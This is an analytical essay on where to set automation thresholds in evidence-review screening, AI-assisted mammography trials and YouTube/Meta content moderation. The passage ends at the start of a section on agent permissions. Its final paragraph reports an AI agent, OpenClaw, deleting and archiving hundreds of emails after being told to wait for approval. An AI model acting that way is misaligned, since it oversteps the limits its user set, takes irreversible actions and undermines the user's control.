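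Published reviews may have gaps for the same reason. When otto-SR repeated and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, it found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. After people checked its output, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the original reviews.

This also affects how far one can trust the tests, because most of them treat the original reviewers' decisions as correct. If a model keeps a relevant paper that the reviewers overlooked, the test counts it as a false alarm, which makes the model look worse than it is. If the model overlooks the paper too, the test doesn't count the miss, and the model looks better than it is.

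One advantage of human mistakes is that they vary. If a tired screener misses a paper, a colleague may catch it, or another team may find it next year. A shared classifier gives the same paper the same low score every time, so every review that relies on it will miss that paper.

A team can use this difference by having one person and one model screen every abstract and keeping any paper that either selects. If the person misses 13% of relevant papers and the model misses 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 0.65%. The real figure would be higher, because some abstracts mislead both. But the model can only add papers to the pile that people read in full, so it cannot cause a miss unless the person becomes careless because of it. The team does have to read more papers. In a search with 10,000 irrelevant papers, a model that keeps 20% of them, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, would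 add up to 2,000 to the pile, and one that keeps 2% would add up to 200.

### What Cochrane and its partners require

In November 2025, four organisations that publish evidence reviews (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) issued joint guidance. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of the review. They remain responsible for the result, must keep human oversight and must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements. The statement also suggests using AI as a second reviewer in rapid reviews, where a single person often screens the abstracts.

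The RAISE recommendations, which the four organisations support, give more detailed advice. *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, by Thomas and Hair, places any use of AI for screening in the category "requires validation within the review". Review teams therefore have to test the software on their own review, even if it has performed well on others. For a small review, the sample sizes worked out above make this difficult.

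The guidance does not specify how well the software must perform. Flemyng, in *Right tool, right job*, writes that reviewers have not agreed on what counts as "good enough" performance, or on how confident they need to be in it. Cochrane has set provisional limits for its own study, which compares AI tools with traditional methods in roughly 15 review updates. It drops a screening tool from the study if the tool's measured recall is below 80%, or if even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions and expected results in the latter part of 2026.

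These limits are meant to weed out poor tools early, and a tool that stays within them may still be unsafe to use alone. Suppose a tool finds 17 of 20 relevant papers. Its measured recall is 85%, with a confidence interval from 62% to 97%, so it stays in the study. An author who wants to leave the rejects unread needs the lower end of that interval to be high, but 20 relevant papers are too few for that.

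## Breast screening: sending low-risk scans to fewer readers

When radiologists overlook a breast cancer, it is usually found later, when the woman notices a lump or returns for her next scan. Screening programmes therefore learn of many of their misses, often a year or two late, which is unusual among triage systems. If software wrongly rejects a research paper, for example, the mistake may never be discovered.

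European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray), because the second reader finds cancers that the first overlooks. If the scan is hard to judge, many programmes hold a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to call the woman back for more tests (a "recall"). Doctors call the share of cancers that a programme finds its sensitivity, which is the same measure as "recall" in the screening of papers.

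Double reading takes a lot of work for each extra cancer it finds. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one more cancer for about 2,300 second readings, or 45 hours of work at the 50 scans an hour they assume. Many countries are short of breast radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in Germany interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer.

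An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed between two screening rounds, after a scan that the programme reported as normal. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* calls the rate of these cancers a key indicator of a programme's quality, and notes that they tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than cancers found at screening. The rate is an imperfect measure of how many cancers readers miss, because some interval cancers grew after the scan and dense tissue hid others. Lång and colleagues report that only 20 to 30% show highly suspicious signs on the earlier scan. The rate also leaves out cancers that readers missed in one round and found in the next.

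AI triage can change double reading in three ways, and a wrong score has a different consequence in each.

| Default | What happens to a low-scoring scan | If the woman has cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Change the order | The usual readers see it later | Her diagnosis takes slightly longer |
| Reduce the readers | One radiologist reads it instead of two | One person has to spot the cancer alone |
| Remove the reader | Nobody reads it | The cancer stays hidden until she has symptoms or her next scan |

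### Changing the order: the US rule on triage software

In the US, a federal regulation allows triage software to change only the order in which scans are read. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classified the first software of this type in February 2018 and added the category to federal regulations as 21 CFR 892.2080 in a final order two years later (FDA, 2020). The software notifies designated clinicians that a time-sensitive scan is ready for review. According to the wording reproduced by Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, the device "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and standard care "remains the default option for all cases".

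The software may not point to a location in the image either. According to the FDA classification page, it gives no information from its analysis beyond triage and notification. Manufacturers have to test its accuracy and its effect on triage, such as how much sooner clinicians see prioritised scans. They must also break the results down by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment, according to FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*.

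With this default, a miss does little harm. Suppose a radiologist has 100 scans to read and the software moves ten of them to the front. A cancer it fails to flag drops by at most ten places, a delay of at most 12 minutes at 50 scans an hour. That hardly matters in breast screening, though it could for a patient with bleeding in the brain.

Changing the order in which scans are read doesn't reduce the amount of reading, but it can still help the women whose scans move forward. AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans* describes a study of 3,468 US scans, which aimed to identify women whose scans a radiologist could read while they waited. The study included only 20 cancers found at screening, so the half in the title is about ten. ICT&Health's *AI triage tool reduces waiting times for breast cancer diagnosis* (2026) reports on a Californian workflow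 that gets high-risk women to further imaging, and a biopsy if they need one, sooner than usual.

The rule defines a type of device and does not ban others. Software that removed scans from the queue would fall outside the definition, so its maker would need another route to authorisation. The triage category was still in the regulations in 2026. eCFR, the government's online edition, now also lists section 892.2055, which was missing from the February 2026 copy on CustomsMobile. This new category covers machine-learning software that takes measurements from images and has a "predetermined change control plan", a set of future updates that the FDA reviews in advance.

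### Reducing the readers: the MASAI trial

The best evidence on using fewer readers comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Transpara 1.7.0, a commercial program, gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans scored 8 or higher. Readers saw the risk score from the start, but they looked at the scan before seeing the marks.

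Scans that the software could not score went to standard double reading, so a technical failure led to more human attention. The first 39,996 women in the AI group included 306 of these cases.

| Score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |
| None | 306 | Two | 0 | – |

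The scores concentrated the cancers very effectively. The riskiest 1.2% of scans contained 56% of all the cancers that this group's readers found.

Interval cancers take two years to count, so the researchers needed an earlier warning if single reading was dangerous. They planned a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, based on the number of cancers found at screening. The local programme normally found about 5 per 1,000 women, and the team could have stopped the trial if the AI group's rate had fallen to 3. The rate was 6.1, so the trial continued. They also checked that the share of women called back did not drop, since a drop could have meant that readers were missing cancers.

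Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) reported the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| Result | AI-supported | Double reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
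|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | |

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the programme correctly cleared. Readers in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and false alarms were about as common in both groups.

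### How much the interval cancers prove

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so AI-supported reading passed narrowly. An 18% increase would mean about one more interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened.

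The 20% margin implicitly sets how much accuracy could be given up to save radiologists' time, much as Cochrane's recall target did for screeners' time. A 20% increase over the control group's rate would be 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women. The AI group needed 0.92 fewer readings per woman, so the margin allowed one extra interval cancer per 2,600 readings saved, or about 52 hours of work. That was the most the researchers would tolerate, and the AI group's observed rate was lower than the control group's.

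The rates correspond to 11 fewer interval cancers in the AI group (82 versus 93), although screening found 76 more cancers in that group. Most of the extra cancers would evidently not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would probably have been found at the next screening round, so finding them sooner may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily.

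The trial gives some support to the more favourable explanation. Hernström and colleagues found 53 more invasive cancers in the AI group, mainly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. They also found 23 more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never do. About half of that increase was high-grade, the type more likely to become dangerous. Later screening rounds will be a better test, because they should find fewer cancers if AI caught them early.

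The extra cancers also show how much an interval-cancer count can leave out. Counting both screening and interval cancers, doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers to begin with. Unless the difference was mostly chance, dozens of women in the control group had cancers that doctors found neither at screening nor in the next two years. Sensitivity leaves out those cancers because it is the number found at screening divided by the total of screening and interval cancers.

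### Removing the reader

According to the table of MASAI's scores, readers read about 5,100 low-scoring scans for each cancer they found. At 50 scans an hour, that takes about 100 hours, more than twice as long as second readers take to find each extra cancer. This is the main argument for leaving such scans unread.

Researchers first used old scans to estimate the losses. In 2019, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues did this in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, using a test set in which about a quarter of the scans showed cancer. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* used 99,489 scans from Norway's national programme. A Spanish trial, AITIC, then tested the idea on 31,301 women in Córdoba between 2022 and 2024. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes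 the trial's results in detail.

| Study | Scores left unread | Share of scans unread | Known cancers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, 2019 | 1–2 | 17% | 1% |
| Test set, 2019 | 1–5 | 47% | 7% |
| Norway | 1–5 | 55% | 15 of 688 (2.2%) |
| Norway | 1–7 | 71% | 21 of 688 (3.1%) |
| Córdoba (AITIC) | 1–7 | 64% | 11 of 252 (4.4%) |

In the Norwegian data, raising the cut-off from 5 to 7 would spare radiologists another 15,297 scans but miss six more cancers. If two radiologists read each scan, that saves about 100 hours of reading for each additional missed cancer. A separate Norwegian study found a similar trade-off for tomosynthesis, a type of mammogram that shows the breast in layers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports that the study's proposed triage would have reduced human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of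 the cancers found at screening.

AITIC used the same version of Transpara as MASAI but tested both systems on every woman's scan. In the standard system, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the AI system, the software declared scans with scores of 1 to 7 normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The number of readings fell from 62,602 to 22,768. The AI system found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for the standard system, but it also called back about 220 more women. The callback rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, a relative increase of nearly 15%, which exceeded the trial's 5% limit on that increase. The researchers concluded that the results demonstrate the "feasibility" of partly automated reading, as quoted in Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

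AITIC found 30 more cancers overall, but this does not show that leaving low-scoring scans unread is safe, because AITIC also gave radiologists AI support on high-scoring scans. The 54 cancers that only the AI system found were all in scans read with that support. The 11 cancers in the unread scans were missed because radiologists no longer read them. A programme could keep the AI support for high-scoring scans and still have one radiologist read the other 19,917. If that radiologist caught all 11 cancers, finding each one would take about 36 hours of work, and longer if some were missed.

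Nine of those 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis scans. Judging by the workload figures for each type of scan, the unread scans included roughly one known cancer per 1,000 tomosynthesis scans and one per 5,400 ordinary mammograms. The rate for ordinary mammograms is close to MASAI's, but it is based on only two cancers. Even so, a programme that uses tomosynthesis should be wary of relying on results from ordinary mammograms.

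In AITIC, radiologists read every scan that the AI system would have left unread, so they could find its misses immediately. Reviewers check rejected papers in the same way, but only a sample of them. AITIC's design could not reveal cancers that both the AI system and the standard readers missed. It also could not measure how many interval cancers the AI system would cause, because women whose cancers only the standard readers found did not have to wait for symptoms.

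Removing the reader also removes someone who may consider what the woman has reported. In the Swedish programme, readers call back a woman who reports a symptom such as a lump if they cannot safely classify her scan as normal. Among the MASAI women with scores of 1 to 9, such reports led to 114 of the 440 callbacks in the safety analysis. If software closes a case on the image alone, the programme needs another way to make sure someone reads what the woman reported.

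### Whether a low score makes people less careful

Keeping a human reader helps only if that person examines the scan properly. In MASAI, every radiologist in the AI group could see the risk score, which could lead to automation bias, the tendency to go along with a computer's judgement even when it is wrong. Older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms changed radiologists' decisions without improving them. Lång and colleagues cite research in which it increased false alarms, and one study in which detection of in situ cancers rose by about a third with no increase in invasive ones.

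The MASAI researchers tried to use this bias. They expected that knowing the risk would make radiologists slower to call back women with low scores and more alert to cancer in those with high scores. Lång and colleagues argue that the scores did no apparent harm, because the rate of false alarms stayed the same. That is reassuring about high scores, but a reader who trusts a low score too much will miss cancers without raising the number of false alarms.

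Radiologists clearly did not just follow the software on the highest-risk scans. They were told to call back every woman in the riskiest 1%, except for obvious false alarms, but they called back only 189 of 490. It is harder to tell how carefully they read the low-risk scans. They found six cancers in 30,464 of them, which could mean that there were hardly any to find or that they looked less carefully.

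The interval cancers are the best available evidence on whether low scores made readers careless. If carelessness had outweighed the benefits of AI, the AI group should have had more of these cancers, but it had slightly fewer. MASAI measured the combined effect of the software, the single reading and any change in readers' attention caused by the scores. The trial cannot separate these effects, but a programme deciding whether to adopt the whole procedure needs the combined result.

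Radiologists' habits may change after a trial ends. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely too much on AI. Most of the trial's 16 radiologists read at least 5,000 scans a year. A radiologist who read 5,000 scans with scores of 1 to 7 in a year would find about one cancer, and approval fatigue can set in after far fewer harmless items. A programme could test for this by adding old scans with known cancers and low scores to the reading list and counting how many the readers catch.

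Another option is to hide the AI's score from the first readers. In the British GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read every scan without seeing the score. If they decided not to recall the woman but the software flagged her scan, two or three senior readers reviewed it. The software could therefore add a check but never remove one. This should find more cancers, but it adds to the readers' work.

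People and software also seem to miss different cancers, which is a reason to combine them. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined 95 cancers. The AI missed 8 of them, and 15 were missed by at least one human first reader. Lobular cancers, which begin in the milk-producing glands, made up 2 of the AI's 8 misses and 6 of the 15 human ones. The numbers are small, and the comparison favours the AI because several people read each scan and a cancer counted as a human miss if any one of them missed it.

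### Other populations and later software

MASAI tested one threshold with one version of the software, one model of X-ray machine and radiologists from one unit. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. The improvement in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and breast densities, but the researchers did not collect data on ethnicity.

Even the same threshold on the same version can divide scans differently in another screening programme. Transpara's makers set its scale so that each score would go to about a tenth of scans, so 70% should score 1 to 7. The actual share was 76% in MASAI's safety analysis and 64% in Córdoba. The highest score, which decided whether a second radiologist read the scan in Sweden, went to 7% of scans instead of 10%. A programme that copied the Swedish rule could therefore have more double reading than MASAI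 did, or less, and should check the scores on its own scans before adopting it.

Updates raise the same problem, because a new version may score the same scan differently. The MASAI team plans to store its mammograms so that researchers can run later versions on them and compare the scores with what happened to the women. This would show which cancers a new version ranks too low, but not how radiologists respond to the new scores, so programmes would still need to track callbacks and interval cancers after an update.

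A much larger trial, EDITH, has begun in England and is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Zhang's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026), adds that the trial will run at 30 sites and that at least one radiologist will still read every scan. EDITH is due to include between six and seven times as many women as MASAI. If a trial of that size divided women evenly between the two methods, it could rule out a rise in interval cancers of about 7%, compared with 20% for MASAI.

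## YouTube and Meta: moving the threshold for automatic removal

In breast screening, a false alarm or a miss harms the same woman, but on a video platform the two mistakes usually harm different people. If software wrongly removes a video, the uploader loses an audience and perhaps some income, while a missed video that breaks the rules harms viewers or the people it attacks. The company that sets the threshold bears only part of the harm in either case.

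YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have moved this threshold in opposite directions. In spring 2020, YouTube let software remove more videos without human review. In January 2025, Meta began requiring more certainty before its software removed a post.

### Two audiences for a doubtful video

"Surface what you are unsure of" is ambiguous advice for a platform, because it could mean showing the item to the public or to a moderator. If a doubtful video stays up, the public can watch it, but a moderator may never see it. Software that takes the video down hides it from the public, and usually no moderator sees it either unless the uploader appeals. The operator therefore has to decide separately who can watch a doubtful video and who will check it.

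| What happens to the video | Can the public see it? | Does a moderator see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stays up | Yes | Only if software flags it or someone reports it |
| Stays up and joins a review queue | Yes | Yes, after a wait |
| Stays up behind a warning | Yes, after a click | Yes, if a moderator adds the warning |
| Stays up but out of recommendations | Yes, but few people come across it | Not necessarily |
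| Comes down until someone reviews it | No | Yes, after a wait |
| Comes down automatically | No | Only if the uploader appeals |

A platform that queues a post for review must also decide whether the public can see it in the meantime. If the post stays up and gets most of its views on the first day, a moderator who reaches it on the second can prevent little of the harm.

Options between leaving a video up and removing it reduce the harm from a wrong decision. According to YouTube, reviewers can put a borderline video behind a warning, turn off comments and sharing, and keep it out of suggested videos. They can also restrict it to adults. YouTube emails the uploader, who can appeal. But its enforcement report omits these restrictions, so outsiders cannot tell how often they are mistaken. If a platform mistakenly reduced a video's distribution without telling the uploader, the error would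 be hidden, because the video would still be there and the uploader would see only that few people were watching.

### YouTube sends its reviewers home

Before the pandemic, YouTube's software flagged videos and people judged most of them. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) states that reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. In March 2020, YouTube announced that it was reducing office staffing and would start using software to remove some videos without human review. The classifier still worked, but many of the people who checked its decisions were unavailable. Michigan Public (2020) reported that Facebook and Twitter also warned that they would make more mistakes.

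With fewer reviewers available, YouTube chose to let its software remove more videos, knowing that some would be harmless. It had also considered removing only as many videos as the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. In the earlier cost formulas, the shortage of reviewers raised the cost of a check and narrowed the review band, so software had to decide more cases alone.

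Where no reviewer is available, the single threshold from those formulas applies and varies by type of harm. If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold is a 10% chance that the video is harmful, and nine in ten of the videos removed at that score will be harmless. YouTube did not publish its thresholds, but it accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, which includes dares that children might copy. Removals in these areas more than tripled. According to MyJoyOnline, child safety overtook spam as the most common reason for removal, at 33.5% of the total.

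YouTube also reduced the penalty for uploaders. Normally a strike stops a channel from posting for a week, and three strikes within 90 days end the channel. During the shortage, YouTube gave no strike when software removed a video without human review, unless YouTube was very confident that the video broke the rules. A wrongful removal would therefore rarely lead to the loss of a channel.

### What the appeals can and cannot count

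The first two rows below show the quarters before and after the change. The removal figures come from Tubefilter (2020), the appeals from MyJoyOnline, and the second-quarter reinstatements from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The third row shows a later quarter, from Google's *Transparency Report*.

| Quarter | Removed | Appealed | Reinstated | Appeals per 100 removals | Successful appeals |
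|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 165,941 | about 41,000 | 2.7 | 25% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,439 | about 161,000 | 2.9 | 50% |
| A later quarter | 9.1 million | 369,398 | 46,372 | 4.1 | 13% |

YouTube wrote that removals more than doubled, but by these totals they rose by 87%. The first quarter also had unusually few removals. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* gives 8,988,500 removals for the second quarter of 2019, and the increase from that figure is 27%.

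The success rate of appeals doubled, which is good evidence that the software made more mistakes than the usual mix of software and people, but we can't tell from this how many more. If every unappealed removal was correct, there were about 161,000 mistakes in the second quarter, or 1.4% of removals. If the unappealed removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there were about 5.6 million. The real number is probably in between, because uploaders with a good case are more likely to appeal, but many don't bother, and those who had received no strike had even less reason to.

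Removals became much less accurate between the two quarters, but people appealed about the same share of them, so the appeal rate alone would not have revealed the problem. The success rate of appeals can be misleading too, because it falls if more people with weak cases appeal, even when the software makes as many mistakes as before. The figures for the two quarters also overlap slightly, because uploaders have 30 days to appeal.

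An appeal is also a poor check if it repeats the mistake in the original decision. At YouTube, a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision hears the appeal. At Meta, AI often decides appeals against wrongful account bans, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*. If the AI that decides appeals misreads the same kind of post as the AI that made the original decisions, few appeals will succeed and the original decisions will look accurate.

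A random sample would have measured YouTube's mistakes much better than appeals did, because it would have included videos whose uploaders never complained. If reviewers had checked 2,000 randomly chosen videos that software removed without human review, they could have estimated the share of wrongful removals to within about two percentage points. Those 2,000 videos would have equaled less than 1% of the number of appeals in the quarter.

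### Bringing the reviewers back

By September 2020, YouTube was returning more decisions to people. *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020) quotes a Financial Times report that the software had removed too much. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the newspaper that the company had chosen to err on the side of protecting users because machines could not be as precise as people. YouTube also needed its reviewers' decisions to train the software. A long period of unreviewed removals would have left the company with fewer examples of harmless videos wrongly flagged.

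It is unclear how much the extra removals protected viewers. YouTube estimates how much it misses with the violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. Staff judge a sample of viewed videos, whether or not the software flagged them. The rate was steady over the six quarters to the end of 2020, according to BusinessWorld's *YouTube discloses prevalence of rule-breaking videos for first time*. In the last quarter of 2020 it was 0.16 to 0.18%, which de Vynck (2021), in *YouTube argues it’s getting better at removing hate speech*, describes as potentially millions of views.

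The rate may have stayed steady because the extra removals made up for having fewer reviewers to catch bad videos. It would also have stayed steady if the extra videos removed were mostly harmless or had few viewers. The reviewer shortage affected the software's decisions and also left a gap in the measurement used to check them. For two weeks on either side of 1 April 2020, YouTube did not have enough reviewers to judge the whole sample.

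A platform can plan for a shortage of reviewers by ranking its content categories in advance. Software can remove suspected child abuse at a fairly low probability, while a doubtful video in a milder category stays up but out of recommendations. YouTube did some of this by becoming more cautious about what it promoted in search and recommendations, as Tubefilter (2020) reported in August. The remaining reviewers should handle appeals first, because restoring a wrongly removed video does little good once people no longer want to watch it. YouTube warned in March that appeals would take longer, but later said that it had assigned extra staff to them. A few reviewers should also keep checking random samples to find out whether the emergency thresholds are working.

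### Meta asks for more certainty

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of posts a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals might be mistakes, not counting its actions against large spam attacks. In January 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Meta would require much higher confidence from its filters before they took a post down. The filters would also focus on illegal content and severe violations, while Meta would wait for someone to report a post before acting on milder ones. Zuckerberg called this a tradeoff and said, "we’re going to catch less bad stuff".

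The announcement combined two changes. A higher threshold leaves up posts that the software rates as fairly likely to break the rules. Waiting for reports also leaves up mild violations that nobody reports, even those the software rates as certain. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) adds that the company switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes and began requiring more than one review for some removals.

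Meta kept stricter defaults where it considered the harm greater. For example, it still hides bullying from teenagers without waiting for a report. In the first half of 2026 it acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content and found more than 97% of them before anyone reported them, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026).

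### Fewer mistakes, or fewer removals

Meta reported that its mistakes in the US halved by the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75% since the effort began. But a platform can make fewer mistakes just by removing less. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 posts it removes are harmless. If it then removes only 500 and the same share is harmless, its mistakes halve to 75, although its software is no more accurate. Removals did fall, by as much as 50% according to eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). For the same reason, the drop in appeals and restored posts that Meta reported that quarter is weak evidence of better decisions.

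Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a better test of whether accuracy improved. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first worldwide figures, which were above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Both are higher than the 80 to 90% implied by the December 2024 estimate, though that estimate was rough and may have covered different content.

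Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the figures come from a labelled sample of the posts Meta has acted on. Unlike appeals data, this sample includes posts whose authors never complained. The figures still depend on the labellers' judgement and do not yet cover every type of enforcement.

Meta also points out that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people posted in the third quarter of 2025. That percentage is small mainly because people post hundreds of billions of items. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for that quarter, or about 570,000 a day in total.

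### Did more harmful content get through?

Precision doesn't measure how much violating content Meta misses, so Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. It reported that prevalence stayed about the same in most categories. The clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
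|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| April–June 2025 | Rose, by Meta's account | Changes to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label the samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

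The figures for late 2025 are from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Over the whole period, prevalence rose from about one view in 1,500 to one in 500. The higher threshold caused some of this increase, as Meta acknowledged for the first half of 2025. Nobody outside the company can tell how much, because Meta changed how it measured prevalence during the period. The company also planned to use AI in the measurement after its March 2026 report. If the AI that labels the sample misses the same posts as the AI that enforces the rules, the measured prevalence will be too low.

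The prevalence of nudity on Facebook, by contrast, fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026. Meta attributes this to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement. A better classifier can reduce misses without causing more wrongful removals, whereas moving an existing classifier's threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other.

Meta also changed some of its rules in January 2025, including those on hateful conduct, so prevalence before and after the change does not measure quite the same thing. SMEX (2025), a digital rights group, argues that because of this, the stable figures probably do not reflect what is happening on the platforms. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 views are of forbidden posts, and new rules then allow the posts that account for 40 of those views. If the newly allowed posts still get 40 views and the posts that are still forbidden go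 from 60 to 100, reported prevalence stays the same, even though views of posts the old rules prohibited have risen from 100 to 140.

An outside count that uses one definition throughout avoids this problem. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives in the six months before and after Meta's change. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, according to ASIS International (2026). Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600 and hateful comments from 6,900 to 30,000.

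The group used language models to classify the comments, and a manual check found the classifications about 79% accurate, according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Classification errors alone are unlikely to explain the rise. Even if all 24,000 earlier comments were abusive and only 79% of the later ones were, abuse would have increased about two and a half times. The evidence that the threshold change caused all of the increase is weaker. A new president took office in the same month as Meta's change, and people may simply have written more angry comments to politicians. The study also did not compare Facebook with a platform that kept its old threshold, and comments to members of Congress are not typical of Facebook.

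### What the Oversight Board found

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions independently, has criticised both wrongful removals and failures to remove harmful content. In April 2025, its *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* described the January changes as hasty and noted that Meta had published no assessment of their effects on human rights. The Board asked Meta to find out whether less automated detection would do more harm in some countries than in others, especially during armed conflicts. The worldwide prevalence of harmful content could stay flat even if it rose sharply in one small country. The Electronic Frontier Foundation was more positive, saying it was encouraged that Meta had recognised the mistakes caused by automated flagging and hoped the lighter restrictions would apply to everyone.

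Relying on user reports to catch errors works only if someone reviews them, as a later case shows. In November 2025, someone posted an apparently AI-generated video of a Scottish councillor making an offensive remark about refugees. The councillor and another person reported it, but Meta's systems did not prioritize it for human review. Both appealed, but still no person reviewed it, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026). The post, an album that included the video, received more than 5,000 views.

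Human review might not have changed the outcome, though. When the Board raised the case, Meta reviewed the video and decided it broke no rules. A majority of the Board disagreed and ordered its removal as hate speech, while a minority thought it should stay up. Members also disagreed about which label it should have had if it stayed up. Precision and prevalence are both calculated from people's judgments about whether posts break the rules, and different people judge cases like this one differently.

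Meta's higher threshold has not prevented serious wrongful removals either. In October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for removing the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, before the midterm elections, and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. The Board asked why the No Kings accounts were not in cross-check, a Meta programme in which a person reviews decisions about certain important accounts before they take effect.

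Restoring an account takes little effort, but an account restored the day after a protest has lost much of its purpose. For political accounts near an election, the undo window may be only a few days, so a person should review the decision before the software acts. The Board also complained that Meta has no public measure of how well it enforces its rules during elections. Worldwide precision of 91% does not show how often Meta wrongly removes political accounts in the week before a vote.

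## Coding and email agents: which actions need permission

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. OpenClaw is an open-source program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a person's computer and accounts. Yue told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began clearing the inbox without waiting. It later wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

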